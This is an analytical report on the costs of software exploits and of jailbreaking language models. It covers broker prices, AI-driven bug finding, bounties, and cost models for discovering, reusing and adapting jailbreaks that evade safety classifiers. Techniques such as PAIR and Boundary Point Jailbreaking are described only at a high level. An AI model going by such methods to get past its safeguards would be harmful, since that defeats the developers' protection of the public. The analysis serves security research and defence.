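Apple's new rewards are hard to reconcile with the idea that price follows difficulty. Apple doubled the reward for a zero-click chain but quadrupled it for a one-click chain, and said it was lowering rewards for attack routes that are uncommon in the real world. An attack route doesn't get easier because criminals and spies seldom use it. Apple is paying for information about the attacks that worry it most, which is a reasonable use of a bounty but makes the amounts a poor measure of attacker cost. Before the change, Apple paid at most $250,000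 for a one-click exploit, while Zerodium had advertised $1.5 million in 2019. The increase to $1 million partly closed that gap.

Some security improvements should even lower exploit prices. If Apple patched holes faster, for example, each exploit would be worth less to a spy agency.

Apple's announcement contains better evidence of the iPhone's security than the size of its rewards. Apple says that the only system-level attacks on iPhones it observes in actual use come from mercenary spyware, which costs millions of dollars to develop and targets very few people. This claim addresses what an attack costs and who can afford one, but it is Apple's own assessment, gives no breakdown of the millions, and covers only the attacks Apple has observed.

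### What exploits cost to develop and how long they last

Ablon and Bogart's study is unusual because it contains data from the seller's side. The exploits they studied came from a single firm, which they called "Busby" to protect its identity (The Intercept, 2017). Once someone had found an exploitable vulnerability, the median time to develop a working exploit was 22 days.

At an assumed and fairly generous rate of $2,000 a day, 22 days of a specialist's work would cost $44,000. In the year the study appeared, Zerodium was offering up to $1.5 million for a zero-click iPhone attack, 34 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair because an attack on a phone usually needs several exploits. But even five, at 22 days each, would cost $220,000 in labour, about a seventh of the offer. The rest would have to cover the search for vulnerabilities, failed attempts and the seller's profit. The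 study's median doesn't include the search, which could be very expensive for a well-defended phone.

Ablon and Bogart nevertheless concluded that labour accounts for little of the price, and that the exploit's value to buyers and the lack of supply matter more. In the passages that blkstone quotes, they add that the buyer often decides what to pay regardless of how long the vulnerability took to find. This is strong evidence against treating prices as costs, although it comes from people in one part of the market.

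An exploit's yearly cost also depends on how long it keeps working. The exploits in the study lasted 6.9 years on average before a patch or a software upgrade made them useless. About a quarter lasted a decade or longer, and another quarter lasted less than 18 months, according to The Intercept. A $1.5 million exploit costs its buyer about $217,000 a year if it lasts 6.9 years, but more than $1 million a year if it lasts less than 18 months. The buyer can't easily tell in advance how long an exploit will last, because Ablon and Bogart found no pattern to which ones survived, and severe vulnerabilities didn't disappear any faster than minor ones.

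The 6.9-year lifetime may not hold for other software or other sellers. Later RAND work, used in a model of what the US Marine Corps should spend on cyber weapons, draws on public data about thousands of known vulnerabilities. It gives average lifetimes of 1,115 and 1,078 days for IT infrastructure, or about three years. With a three-year lifetime, the same $1.5 million exploit would cost roughly $500,000 a year. A shorter expected lifetime can therefore more than double the buyer's yearly cost without changing the developer's cost.

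### The cheap end of the market

Ordinary criminals pay far less for exploits than governments do. Allodi (2018), in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, reports from inside a Russian cybercrime market that he calls RuMarket. He first registered under a false name in 2011. He lost access in 2013, when inactive members were expelled after the Russian police arrested one of the market's prominent figures, and he spent more than six months building a reputation on related forums before he was readmitted.

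The 38 exploit packages he found there cost between $100 and $8,000, with a median of $1,500. An exploit sold on its own cost about $3,000 on average. Renting an exploit kit, a service that handles the whole attack from luring victims to installing malicious software, cost about $700 on average for three weeks.

These exploits were cheap because they all attacked vulnerabilities already listed in the public US database, so they worked only on people who hadn't installed the patch. Half of the standalone exploits reached the market within 75 days of the vulnerability's publication, but the median for exploits in kits was 294 days. Older exploits were cheaper, although those for Microsoft and Adobe products kept their value better than those for Oracle's. The sellers could also spread their costs over many customers, whereas a broker who promises exclusivity has to recover the whole price from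 one buyer.

RuMarket offers another reason to be careful with price trends. Prices for standalone exploits rose over the years while prices for kits fell, even though most exploits on the market targeted the same few vendors' products. Allodi attributes this to the business model, since kits became a mass-market product while standalone exploits remained a niche. An observer might have concluded that Windows was getting safer from the standalone prices alone, or less safe from the kit prices alone.

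Allodi found that when the price of an exploit doubled, the odds that criminals used it on a large scale fell by half. If a $1,000 exploit had odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% chance), a similar one at $2,000 would have odds of 1 to 8 (about 11%). The study was observational, so something else about the expensive exploits may have kept criminals away. It also covered only attacks numerous enough for the security company Symantec to notice, which leaves out a spy who targets a dozen people.

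### What AI-driven bug finding cost in 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the cost of searching for vulnerabilities, which the exploit market had rarely provided. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes using the company's new model to find vulnerabilities in widely used software. In each run, the model started with a different file, read the code, tested suspected vulnerabilities on the actual program and then wrote a report.

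The most critical vulnerability the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash machines remotely. The single run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. This is the relevant figure under Schechter's definition, which includes failed searches.

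The search also produced several dozen other findings, so the average cost per finding was probably around $500, but that average mixes serious flaws with minor ones. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a program that handles video for a large part of the internet, cost roughly $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities, including one that every human reviewer and automated test had missed for 16 years. Carlini and colleagues didn't consider that one critical and thought it would be difficult to exploit.

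Turning a vulnerability into an exploit is a separate expense. The researchers gave the model a list of known Linux vulnerabilities that already had patches. It chose 40 that looked usable and wrote a working exploit in more than half of the attempts. One of the harder ones took less than a day and cost under $2,000. If the failures cost as much as that success, each working exploit cost less than $4,000 on average. Exploits in Ablon and Bogart's study took a median of 22 days to develop, which is $44,000 of labour at the rate assumed above, so the model may have cut this part of the cost by a factor of ten or more. That factor is only a rough guess because the two sets of exploits are different.

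Comparing models on the same software is cleaner. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser but turned them into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. If the number of attempts was similar, Mythos Preview needed about one-ninetieth as many attempts per exploit.

Attackers may also need less skill than before. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model in the evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning.

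These figures come from the company that makes the model, and they appear to cover only the cost of running it. They leave out the researchers' salaries and the pay of the contractors who checked the reports by hand. In 198 reviewed reports, the contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time, so the checking mostly confirmed the model's reports rather than weeding out false alarms. A vendor still needs that check before it can repair anything, but a criminal might skip it and see whether the exploit works.

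The model also failed at some things attackers would very much like to do. It found flaws in Linux that an outsider could trigger over the network, but other layers of protection kept it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. The $2,000 exploit needed an account on the machine and a permission that most well-protected machines disable. Carlini and colleagues expect hard barriers to remain useful, but they expect protections that only make an attack tedious to become much weaker, because tedium doesn't deter a model. If they are right, AI will reduce attacker cost most where that cost came from patient labour.

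The effect on cost to break depends on who can use such models, because Schechter's measure is the lowest cost to any attacker. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, then in August 2026 extended access to its successor, Mythos 5, for defensive work (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). By then, other developers were catching up. lucavauda cites results from the Chinese company Z.ai for GLM-5.3, whose parameters it planned to release. The model scored 84.5 on a test of finding vulnerabilities, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8, but was about 20 points behind on a test of exploiting them. If those results hold up, criminals will be able to find vulnerabilities cheaply before they can exploit them as cheaply.

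### Bounties and broker prices since then

The clearest change in rewards so far has been an increase, although one might expect them to fall if finding flaws has become much cheaper. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its rewards for security flaws in its products, which are separate from its rewards for jailbreaks. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses.

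OpenAI raised its maximum bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, and the $100,000 base for exceptional discoveries didn't change in November. The increase to the $172,000 reported in headlines comes from bonuses. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives multipliers of 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a good report, and the total of $171,925 implies another 1.15 for researchers in the top loyalty tier.

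The same multipliers apply to OpenAI's other example, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that the reward would go from $6,500 to $51,577, almost eight times as much. The new total is a $30,000 base plus all three bonuses, so the base rose about 4.6-fold and the bonuses account for the rest of the increase. Both totals are illustrations, and OpenAI hasn't said it paid anyone either amount. In one actual payment, the security firm Parameter Labs got only $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats.

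ChatGPT can't have become several times harder to break into on the day OpenAI raised its bug bounties. Punto Informatico considers the old rewards rather low compared with competitors', which would be reason enough to raise them. OpenAI presented the increase as a response to a greater threat, and Hale (2026) takes its title, *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*, from the company's explanation. A vendor that expects more attacks has good reason to pay more for reports even if each flaw has become cheaper to find.

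Reports that cost little to generate have made some bounties harder to run. The open-source project curl, whose software many other programs use to transfer data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable reports, some of them written with AI. If a report costs $1 to generate and has a 1% chance of earning $500, it earns $5 on average, but the project has to read about a hundred reports to find a real flaw. OpenAI's 15% bonus for good reports that include a reproducible demonstration should encourage researchers to check more of their own work. However, Clubic notes that OpenAI didn't describe its new rules as a response to AI-generated reports.

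Vendors may also pay to search for flaws themselves instead of paying outsiders who find them. When a thousand runs of a model cost less than $20,000, a company can do them before each release and save its bounties for the flaws the model misses. Anthropic's announcement in August included a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, and engineers at OpenAI use its models to find and reproduce flaws. Bounties could then rise because only the difficult flaws are left, or fall because vendors need outsiders less.

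There is very little evidence on what brokers have done since Mythos Preview. lucavauda expected cheap bug finding to push the market towards small, obscure programs that had never been worth attacking, and was struck that a full iPhone chain was still priced at up to $7 million. He compares this with the $20,000 search of OpenBSD and sees a widening gap. But that search found a way to crash a machine, while Crowdfense wants full control of a phone, so the two figures don't show how much profit anyone could make. The $7 million is also the same maximum that Crowdfense published in 2024. Brokers may have seen no reason to change their offers, or they may not have updated the list, as Zelenyuk said of his rivals in 2023.

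## What makes up the cost of a jailbreak

The search that turned up a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD cost nearly $20,000, but anyone who heard about the flaw before the patch could have used it for almost nothing. Jailbreaks also cost much more to find than to use. The discovery cost is what an attacker spends to find a jailbreak and check that it works, and the cost per use is what he spends each time he asks the model a question with it. Both can include attempts, skilled people's time, lost accounts and the risk of getting caught. The attacker may also get a worse answer than the model could have given.

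### What the attacker pays for

An attempt is one request to the model, and its price depends on the length of the request and the answer. Safeguards increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. If each attempt succeeded independently at these rates, an attacker would need on average about 23 attempts per success instead of 1.2. At an assumed 10 cents per attempt, a success would cost $2.27 instead of 12 cents, which is still too little to deter an attacker.

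Bans make failed attempts much more expensive. Suppose the developer closes an account after ten blocked requests, and replacing it costs $20 in money and trouble. The 22 or so failures before a success would use up about two accounts, or $43, which is nearly twenty times the price of the attempts themselves.

When a person searches for the jailbreak, skilled time is probably the largest part of the discovery cost, and the work can continue after the first success. The US think tank CNAS (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within hours, but took days to extend it to longer, multi-step tasks.

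The risk of detection covers anything worse than a lost account, such as a police investigation. Its expected cost is the probability of getting caught times the loss. For example, a 0.1% chance of a loss that the attacker values at $1 million adds $1,000 to the cost. Both numbers are guesses and vary widely between attackers. Most of this risk probably falls on the person who finds the jailbreak, because the search leaves a long record of refused requests.

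### Spreading the cost of discovery

An attacker pays for discovery once, so the share that each use has to carry depends on how often he can use the jailbreak before the developer patches the hole:

average cost per use = D ÷ N + u

where D is the discovery cost, N the number of uses before the patch and u the cost per use. Schechter's thief spread the price of his exploit over many thefts in the same way.

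The table compares an attacker who finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret with a follower who reads about one online. All its numbers are assumptions or are calculated from assumptions.

| | Lone attacker | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on discovery | 40 hours at $100 = $4,000 | half an hour at $20 = $10 |
| Attempts during discovery | 3,000 at $0.10 = $300 | none |
| Accounts lost during discovery | 10 at $20 = $200 | none |
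| Discovery cost (D) | $4,500 | $10 |
| Cost per use (u) | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Uses before the patch (N) | 30 | 5 |
| Average cost per use | $150.50 | $2.50 |

The 50 cents per use consists of 10 cents for the request and 40 cents towards a new $20 account, assuming the developer bans each account after 50 uses. The follower gets fewer uses because the developer can read the same post and will probably fix the flaw sooner, but he still pays a sixtieth as much per use as the lone attacker.

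Nearly all of the lone attacker's cost is discovery, so the timing of the patch matters more to him than what he pays for each use. His average cost per use is $15.50 if he gets 300 uses before the patch, and $1,500.50 if he gets three. Patching ten times as fast therefore makes each use about ten times as expensive, as would making the jailbreak ten times as hard to find.

Schechter defined the cost to break as the lowest cost to anyone, so publishing a jailbreak also lowers that cost. Until the jailbreak is patched, the cost to break is the $10.50 that a follower spends on his first use, regardless of what the finder spent.

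People pass jailbreaks on to others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking techniques. A group like that has to discover a technique only once, and then has to teach it to its members.

### How a jailbreak differs from a software exploit

Exploits and jailbreaks are both easy to copy, but using a copied jailbreak often takes no technical skill. Using a jailbreak can also reveal it to the developer, because a developer that runs its own model receives every jailbreak as an incoming request. Software companies rarely see the attacks on their customers' computers.

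A jailbreak may also fail at random, because language models usually choose their words partly by chance. The same text can succeed once and fail a minute later, so an attacker needs many tests to show that a jailbreak is reliable. One that works only 69% of the time will still pass eight tests in a row about one time in twenty. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the non-profit FAR.AI, includes this testing in its dollar-cost formula and calculates that an attacker needs about a hundred test requests to confirm that a jailbreak works on at least three quarters of the questions in a domain.

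Even a reliable jailbreak of a hosted model may stop working at any time, because the developer can change the filters for all users at once without telling anyone. Software exploits can last for years, and some still work after a patch is released because users don't install it. The developer of an open-weight model can't patch a copy that someone has already downloaded, or ban its owner, so N has no limit and the discovery cost per use shrinks towards zero as N grows.

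After a patch, an attacker may not have to start over. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they built new versions on the same principles. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers also used an automated system to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. If the lone attacker can adapt his $4,500 jailbreak for $500 after each patch, and each version lasts for 30 uses, his average cost per use falls from $150.50 towards $17.

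### How quickly developers patch and ban

Very little public evidence shows how many times an attacker can use a jailbreak before it is patched. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that policymakers and the public cannot see how quickly they do so. They want an independent organisation to publish how long fixes take for each model.

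Barton-Cooper and Gleave have had mixed experiences reporting jailbreaks to developers. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted guidance on making a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. xAI may have fixed the flaw without telling him, but he had no way to know. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has contacts at many developers, found that they listen but dispute how severe a jailbreak is and set their own timetables. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

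The clearest case of a quick fix involved Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards, and within days of the launch the US government cut off access to it. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* reports that Anthropic then added a classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use this jailbreak. Quartz (2026) reported the end of the export controls at the start of July, so the fix probably took less than a month, though few jailbreaks will put a developer under that much pressure.

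Banning accounts can also make a jailbreak much more expensive. If a developer blocked 99% of attempts and each had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would need a hundred attempts per success on average, which would cost $10 at 10 cents each. If the developer also banned an account after every ten blocked requests, the attacker would lose about ten accounts per success, adding $200 at $20 per account.

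Some developers also look for jailbreaks that nobody has reported to them. Anthropic pays outside firms to monitor public forums and black markets, and it has prepared a range of rapid responses. Its help page *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form for submitting universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats. The form makes Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that researchers outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to report such jailbreaks seem too strong in Anthropic's case, although it doesn't guarantee a fast fix.

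There is even less evidence on how quickly accounts are banned, which matters because an attacker who already has his answer loses little more than the account. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts involved in cyber misuse and found that, together, they had used AI for every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to final impact. This suggests that some attackers got substantial help before anyone stopped them, though they may not always have needed a jailbreak.

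### One question or many

A narrow jailbreak, unlike a universal one, gets an answer to only one question or a few closely related ones. It often takes less work to find because the attacker can tailor it to a single request and doesn't have to show that it works on others. He may also need fewer attempts, which gives the developer less chance to notice him.

Suppose, as before, that a narrow jailbreak costs $200 to find and a universal one costs $4,500. An attacker with a single question saves $4,300 by choosing the narrow one. If he needs a new narrow jailbreak for every question, the universal one becomes cheaper from the 23rd question onwards. A beginner who needs help at every stage of a project could easily have that many questions. An expert might be stuck on only one step, and even a fast patch would arrive too late to stop him.

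The Fable 5 jailbreak led the government to intervene, even though Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as an alleged narrow jailbreak. Afterwards, Anthropic proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. SecurityBrief UK lists the scale's four measures as capability gain (whether the jailbreak offers attackers more than public tools already do), breadth of that gain, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. A narrow jailbreak scores low on breadth but can score high on the other three. Discoverability corresponds roughly to the discovery cost, and ease of weaponisation to the work needed to put the jailbreak to use.

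A jailbreak can also be broad by working on several companies' models. *Quantifying the Unruly*, a scoring system from the AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN, rates a jailbreak as more dangerous if it works on models from independent vendors. The cost of finding such a jailbreak is also spread over more uses, because the attacker can keep using it on other companies' models after one company patches it.

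### The jailbreak tax

Most jailbreak tests count any forbidden help as a success, without checking whether the help is any good. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy a model loses when someone jailbreaks it. This is hard to do with real weapons questions, because judging a bomb design takes an expert, and the researcher also needs to know how good the design would have been from the same model without safeguards.

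They solved both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 school maths problems and some harder competition problems. For Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 models, they either instructed the model to refuse the subject or trained it to. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on Anthropic's safety training and reworded the maths problems to sound dangerous, for example by replacing ordinary objects with bombs. To check that the strange wording wasn't causing wrong answers, they also wrote harmless versions about things like unicorns, and kept only the problems that the model solved in that form.

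They then tried eight kinds of jailbreak and calculated

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ baseline accuracy

The baseline is the model's accuracy before the researchers made it refuse, and the jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions the model answered. A tax of zero means the attacker gets the model's full ability, and a tax of 100% means he gets only wrong answers.

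The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. PAIR, an automated attack in which another AI model rewords the request, imposed a 91% tax on the medium-sized Llama model, reducing its accuracy on the school maths problems from 93.9% to about 8%. Other attacks barely reduced the same model's accuracy, so the refusals themselves hadn't damaged its ability. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a similar attack got answers to more than 99% of the questions, but the jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 26%. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between an attack's success rate and its tax.

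The tax was no higher on harder maths problems, and it was mostly about the same for larger Llama models as for smaller ones. In one problem, the model had to compare two workers' earnings, and the correct difference was 20 kilograms of cargo. When the researchers changed the cargo to drugs and jailbroke the model, it explained its reasoning in detail but arrived at 7 kilograms. An attacker who needed the model's help to solve the problem might not have noticed the error.

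In terms of money, the tax raises the cost of each correct answer:

cost per correct answer = average cost per use ÷ (baseline accuracy × (1 − tax))

If the model is normally right 90% of the time, the follower who pays $2.50 per use pays $2.78 per correct answer with no tax, $3.75 with a 26% tax, and about $31 with a 91% tax. These figures leave out what he spends to find out which answers are correct, which could easily be more.

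More recent models seem to lose much less capability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers rather than academic papers. For each one, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. On average, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7% at maximum thinking effort.

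Even the 7.7% comes mainly from one test, on planning DNA cloning, where Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four tests it lost between nothing and about 6%. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 also beat Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model running without a jailbreak, on every test. An attacker might therefore do better to jailbreak the strongest model than to use a weaker one without a jailbreak.

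Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the stronger models' ability to understand a disguised question. Nikolić and colleagues may have seen no benefit from larger models because the attacks that degraded answers most in their study had another AI model reword the request, and a better target model can't recover a question that the rewording has garbled. Zhu and colleagues used only fixed templates. The two studies therefore contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, but the newer one is the better guide to current models.

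Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, so a low tax on them is of limited use to an attacker. The important exception is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack. On the three models that the classifiers protect, it evaded the classifiers on 92–100% of 25 harmful biology prompts and reduced accuracy on the harmless test questions by less than 5%. Versions that were better at evading the classifiers didn't reduce accuracy more, so developers can't count on stronger filters to force attackers to accept worse answers.

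The study covers only Anthropic's models and assumes that harmless biology questions are a fair substitute for harmful ones. All four researchers work at Anthropic, but their conclusion is unflattering to the company. They advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe.

A small tax can still matter if an attacker needs many correct answers. Suppose he needs ten, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Without a tax, he has a 35% chance of getting all ten right. A tax of 7.7% lowers that chance to 16%.

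The tax may also be higher on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 open-ended biology tasks that required it to search for information and delegate work. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, compared with 8–15% for Opus 4.6 on the multiple-choice tests. The researchers adapted these jailbreaks from ones designed for single questions, and a more skilled attacker might lose less. Timm and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the tax disappears as models improve, which is nearly true for short questions but not yet established for long tasks.

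## Jailbreak cost in computation and in dollars

A jailbreak that barely degrades a model's answers can still take a lot of computation or money to find. In the summer of 2026, Ehghaghi and colleagues counted the computation that attacks use, and FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would pay in usage fees.

### Counting the computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues wanted something like a cipher's work factor for language models. They chose to count arithmetic operations, which depend neither on the attacker's hardware nor on anyone's price list. A model performs about two operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it processes, so

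operations per run ≈ 2 × N × L

where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters that handles 250 tokens needs about 3.5 trillion operations. The cost of an attempt is the sum of all such runs. It includes the target model, any second model that helps the attacker, and the model that judges whether the attack worked.

The researchers then plot a risk-compute curve, which shows how the share of successful requests grows with the average computation per request. Suppose an attacker has four harmful requests, and each attempt takes 10 trillion operations. One request succeeds on the first attempt, another on the second and another on the fourth, while the last never succeeds. After one attempt at each, he has a 25% success rate and has used 10 trillion operations per request. After two rounds he has a 50% success rate and has used an average of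 17.5 trillion, because he stopped trying the request that had succeeded. After four rounds he has a 75% success rate and an average of 27.5 trillion.

One summary of the curve is the compute to 50% risk, the average computation per request at the point where at least half of the requests have succeeded. In the example, it is 17.5 trillion operations, which is the total of 70 trillion divided by all four requests. The computation per success is higher, at 35 trillion operations, because only two of the requests have succeeded.

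The other summary describes the whole curve:

average efficiency = area under the curve ÷ largest average computation

If the curve starts at zero, the example gives 0.375, meaning the success rate averaged 37.5% over the range of budgets. Ehghaghi and colleagues report efficiency per trillion operations, but their formula gives a number without a unit, so the published values seem to include a second division by computation. The values are still useful for comparing attacks that never reach a 50% success rate. On one model, neither of two attacks reached 50%, but one was seven times as efficient as the other.

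The study tests three kinds of attack on ten open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The attacks need very different amounts of computation. The one that needs the least runs the target model once per attempt, and the second also runs a helper model once. The one that needs the most runs the target well over a hundred times per attempt and requires access to its parameters. The study allowed each attack up to ten attempts at every request in two benchmarks, one with 200 requests and one with 100, and repeated the whole experiment ten times.

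The table shows the compute to 50% risk on the larger benchmark, in trillions of operations, for the nine models they attacked directly.

| Model | Parameters | Cheap attack | Middling attack | Expensive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, before any safety training | 8 billion | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | 8 billion | 52.4 | not reached | not reached |
| Tulu 3, after training on preferences | 8 billion | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
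| Tulu 3, final version | 8 billion | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen2.5, small | 0.5 billion | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, medium | 3 billion | 13.4 | 33.9 | 173.7 |
| Qwen2.5, large | 7 billion | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 21.2 | 31.3 | not reached |
| Qwen3 with extra safety training | 4 billion | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

The Tulu 3 rows are the most informative because they show one model, at the same size, at four stages of training. Training on example answers meant that the lower-computation attack needed almost six times as much computation to break the model. The later stages, which had other aims besides refusal, undid about half of that increase. The success rate after ten attempts also rose from 50% to 90% over those later stages, so the loss of protection doesn't just reflect the choice to count operations. Developers usually release the final version, which in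 this case was not the hardest to break.

Extra safety training raised the cost of the cheap and middling attacks on Qwen3, but it also made the expensive attack work on more than half of the requests for the first time. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the training used attacks written in ordinary language, which the expensive attack doesn't resemble. By Schechter's definition, only the lowest cost matters. The cheap attack had the lowest cost on all nine models, so by that standard the extra training raised the cost of breaking Qwen3 by about a sixth.

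The average also hides differences between subjects. On the safety-trained Qwen3, the low-compute attack needed about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime. The model's greater resistance to harassment requests does little to hinder an attacker who wants help with hacking.

The models rank in nearly the same order of difficulty on both benchmarks. This agreement supports the ranking, but the benchmarks are not entirely independent, because some of the requests in the smaller one come from the larger one.

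### Do larger models cost more to break?

From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the computation used rose 20-fold for the more compute-intensive attack but only 2.8-fold for the less intensive one. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model well against compute-intensive attacks but hardly at all against those that need little computation.

Most of the 20-fold rise in computation comes from using a formula that includes the target model's number of parameters. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each run of it takes about 15 times the computation, even if it is just as easy to jailbreak. That leaves a factor of about 1.3 for extra attempts, though the true factor may be somewhat higher because the judge's share of the computation doesn't grow with the target. The attack's success rate after ten attempts is better evidence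 that the largest model is harder to jailbreak. It fell from 99% on the smallest model to 73% on the largest, and it doesn't depend on how computation is counted.

The judge creates a bigger problem for the low-compute attack. According to the paper, the judge has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens per attempt, which would take roughly 30 trillion operations. The answer from the largest Qwen2.5 model takes about 4 trillion. If the judge uses most of the computation, and the same amount on every attempt, the total can't grow much with the size of the target model. An attacker may also not need a judge, since he can read the answers himself.

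The published totals don't fit this description either. Ten of the 24 numbers in the table are smaller than a single call to the judge would require at the stated input length. The researchers probably based their calculations on shorter inputs than the text describes. Comparisons between models of the same size should still hold, but the absolute totals are doubtful.

Someone who attacks a hosted model pays the developer's price per token, and the developer pays for the computation. If a new model takes 15 times as much computation per token but its price per token only doubles, an attack that uses the same number of tokens costs the attacker twice as much.

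These costs would be negligible even for attackers using their own hardware. A full run of the expensive attack on one model, with 200 requests and up to ten attempts at each, took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor. At an assumed rent of $1 an hour, that is at most 5 cents per request. The cheap and mid-priced attacks took an hour or less, or at most half a cent per request. No safeguard on these small models makes an attack expensive enough to deter anyone, and the study is useful mainly for comparing safeguards.

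The expensive attack requires access to the model's parameters, so an attacker can't run it directly on a hosted model. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead prepared the attack on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, then used it on an 8-billion-parameter model that stood in for a closed one. It succeeded on 15% of the requests in the larger benchmark and 6% of those in the smaller. The success rate stopped rising after the first few attempts, so more computation wouldn't have helped the attacker much.

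Evidence from larger commercial models also suggests that scale doesn't automatically make models more resistant to jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) compared models' scores on capability benchmarks with their jailbreak resistance and found an R² of 0.097, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Capability isn't the same as size, but larger models are usually more capable. Davies, of UK AISI, credits the improvements in safety to engineering investment.

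### FAR.AI's dollar formula

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, gives jailbreak costs in dollars, which is what outside attackers spend. It compares four hosted models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

The researchers combined more than 60 known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 candidate attacks. They assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500. They also wrote or collected 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. They first tested each candidate on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they tested it on 24 others, and if it again worked on at least half, they tested it on all 72. A candidate that worked on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for the model and domain tested.

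To turn the results into a price, FAR.AI imagines an attacker who works through the candidates in random order and stops at the first universal jailbreak:

expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy

The price per attempt is what the developer charges for the tokens in the request and the answer.

The number of attempts per candidate depends on how the attacker tests. He screens each candidate with eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than four. If it passes, he continues to a total of 103 requests. On average that makes

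attempts per candidate = 8 + s × (103 − 8)

where s is the share of candidates that pass the screening. The figure of 103 comes from a standard statistical calculation. It is the number of requests he needs to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works only 75% of the time, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the worse one and an 80% chance of recognising the better one. To tell 80% from 75% he would need 441, and the cost would roughly quadruple. The dollar figure therefore depends partly on how sure the attacker wants to be. Plenty of attackers would be satisfied after a dozen good answers.

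The number of candidates per success is simply how many he has to try, on average, before he finds one that works.

The redundancy factor corrects for successes that resemble each other. For ten successful candidates, it is 1 if they share no techniques and close to 10 if they are all essentially the same attack.

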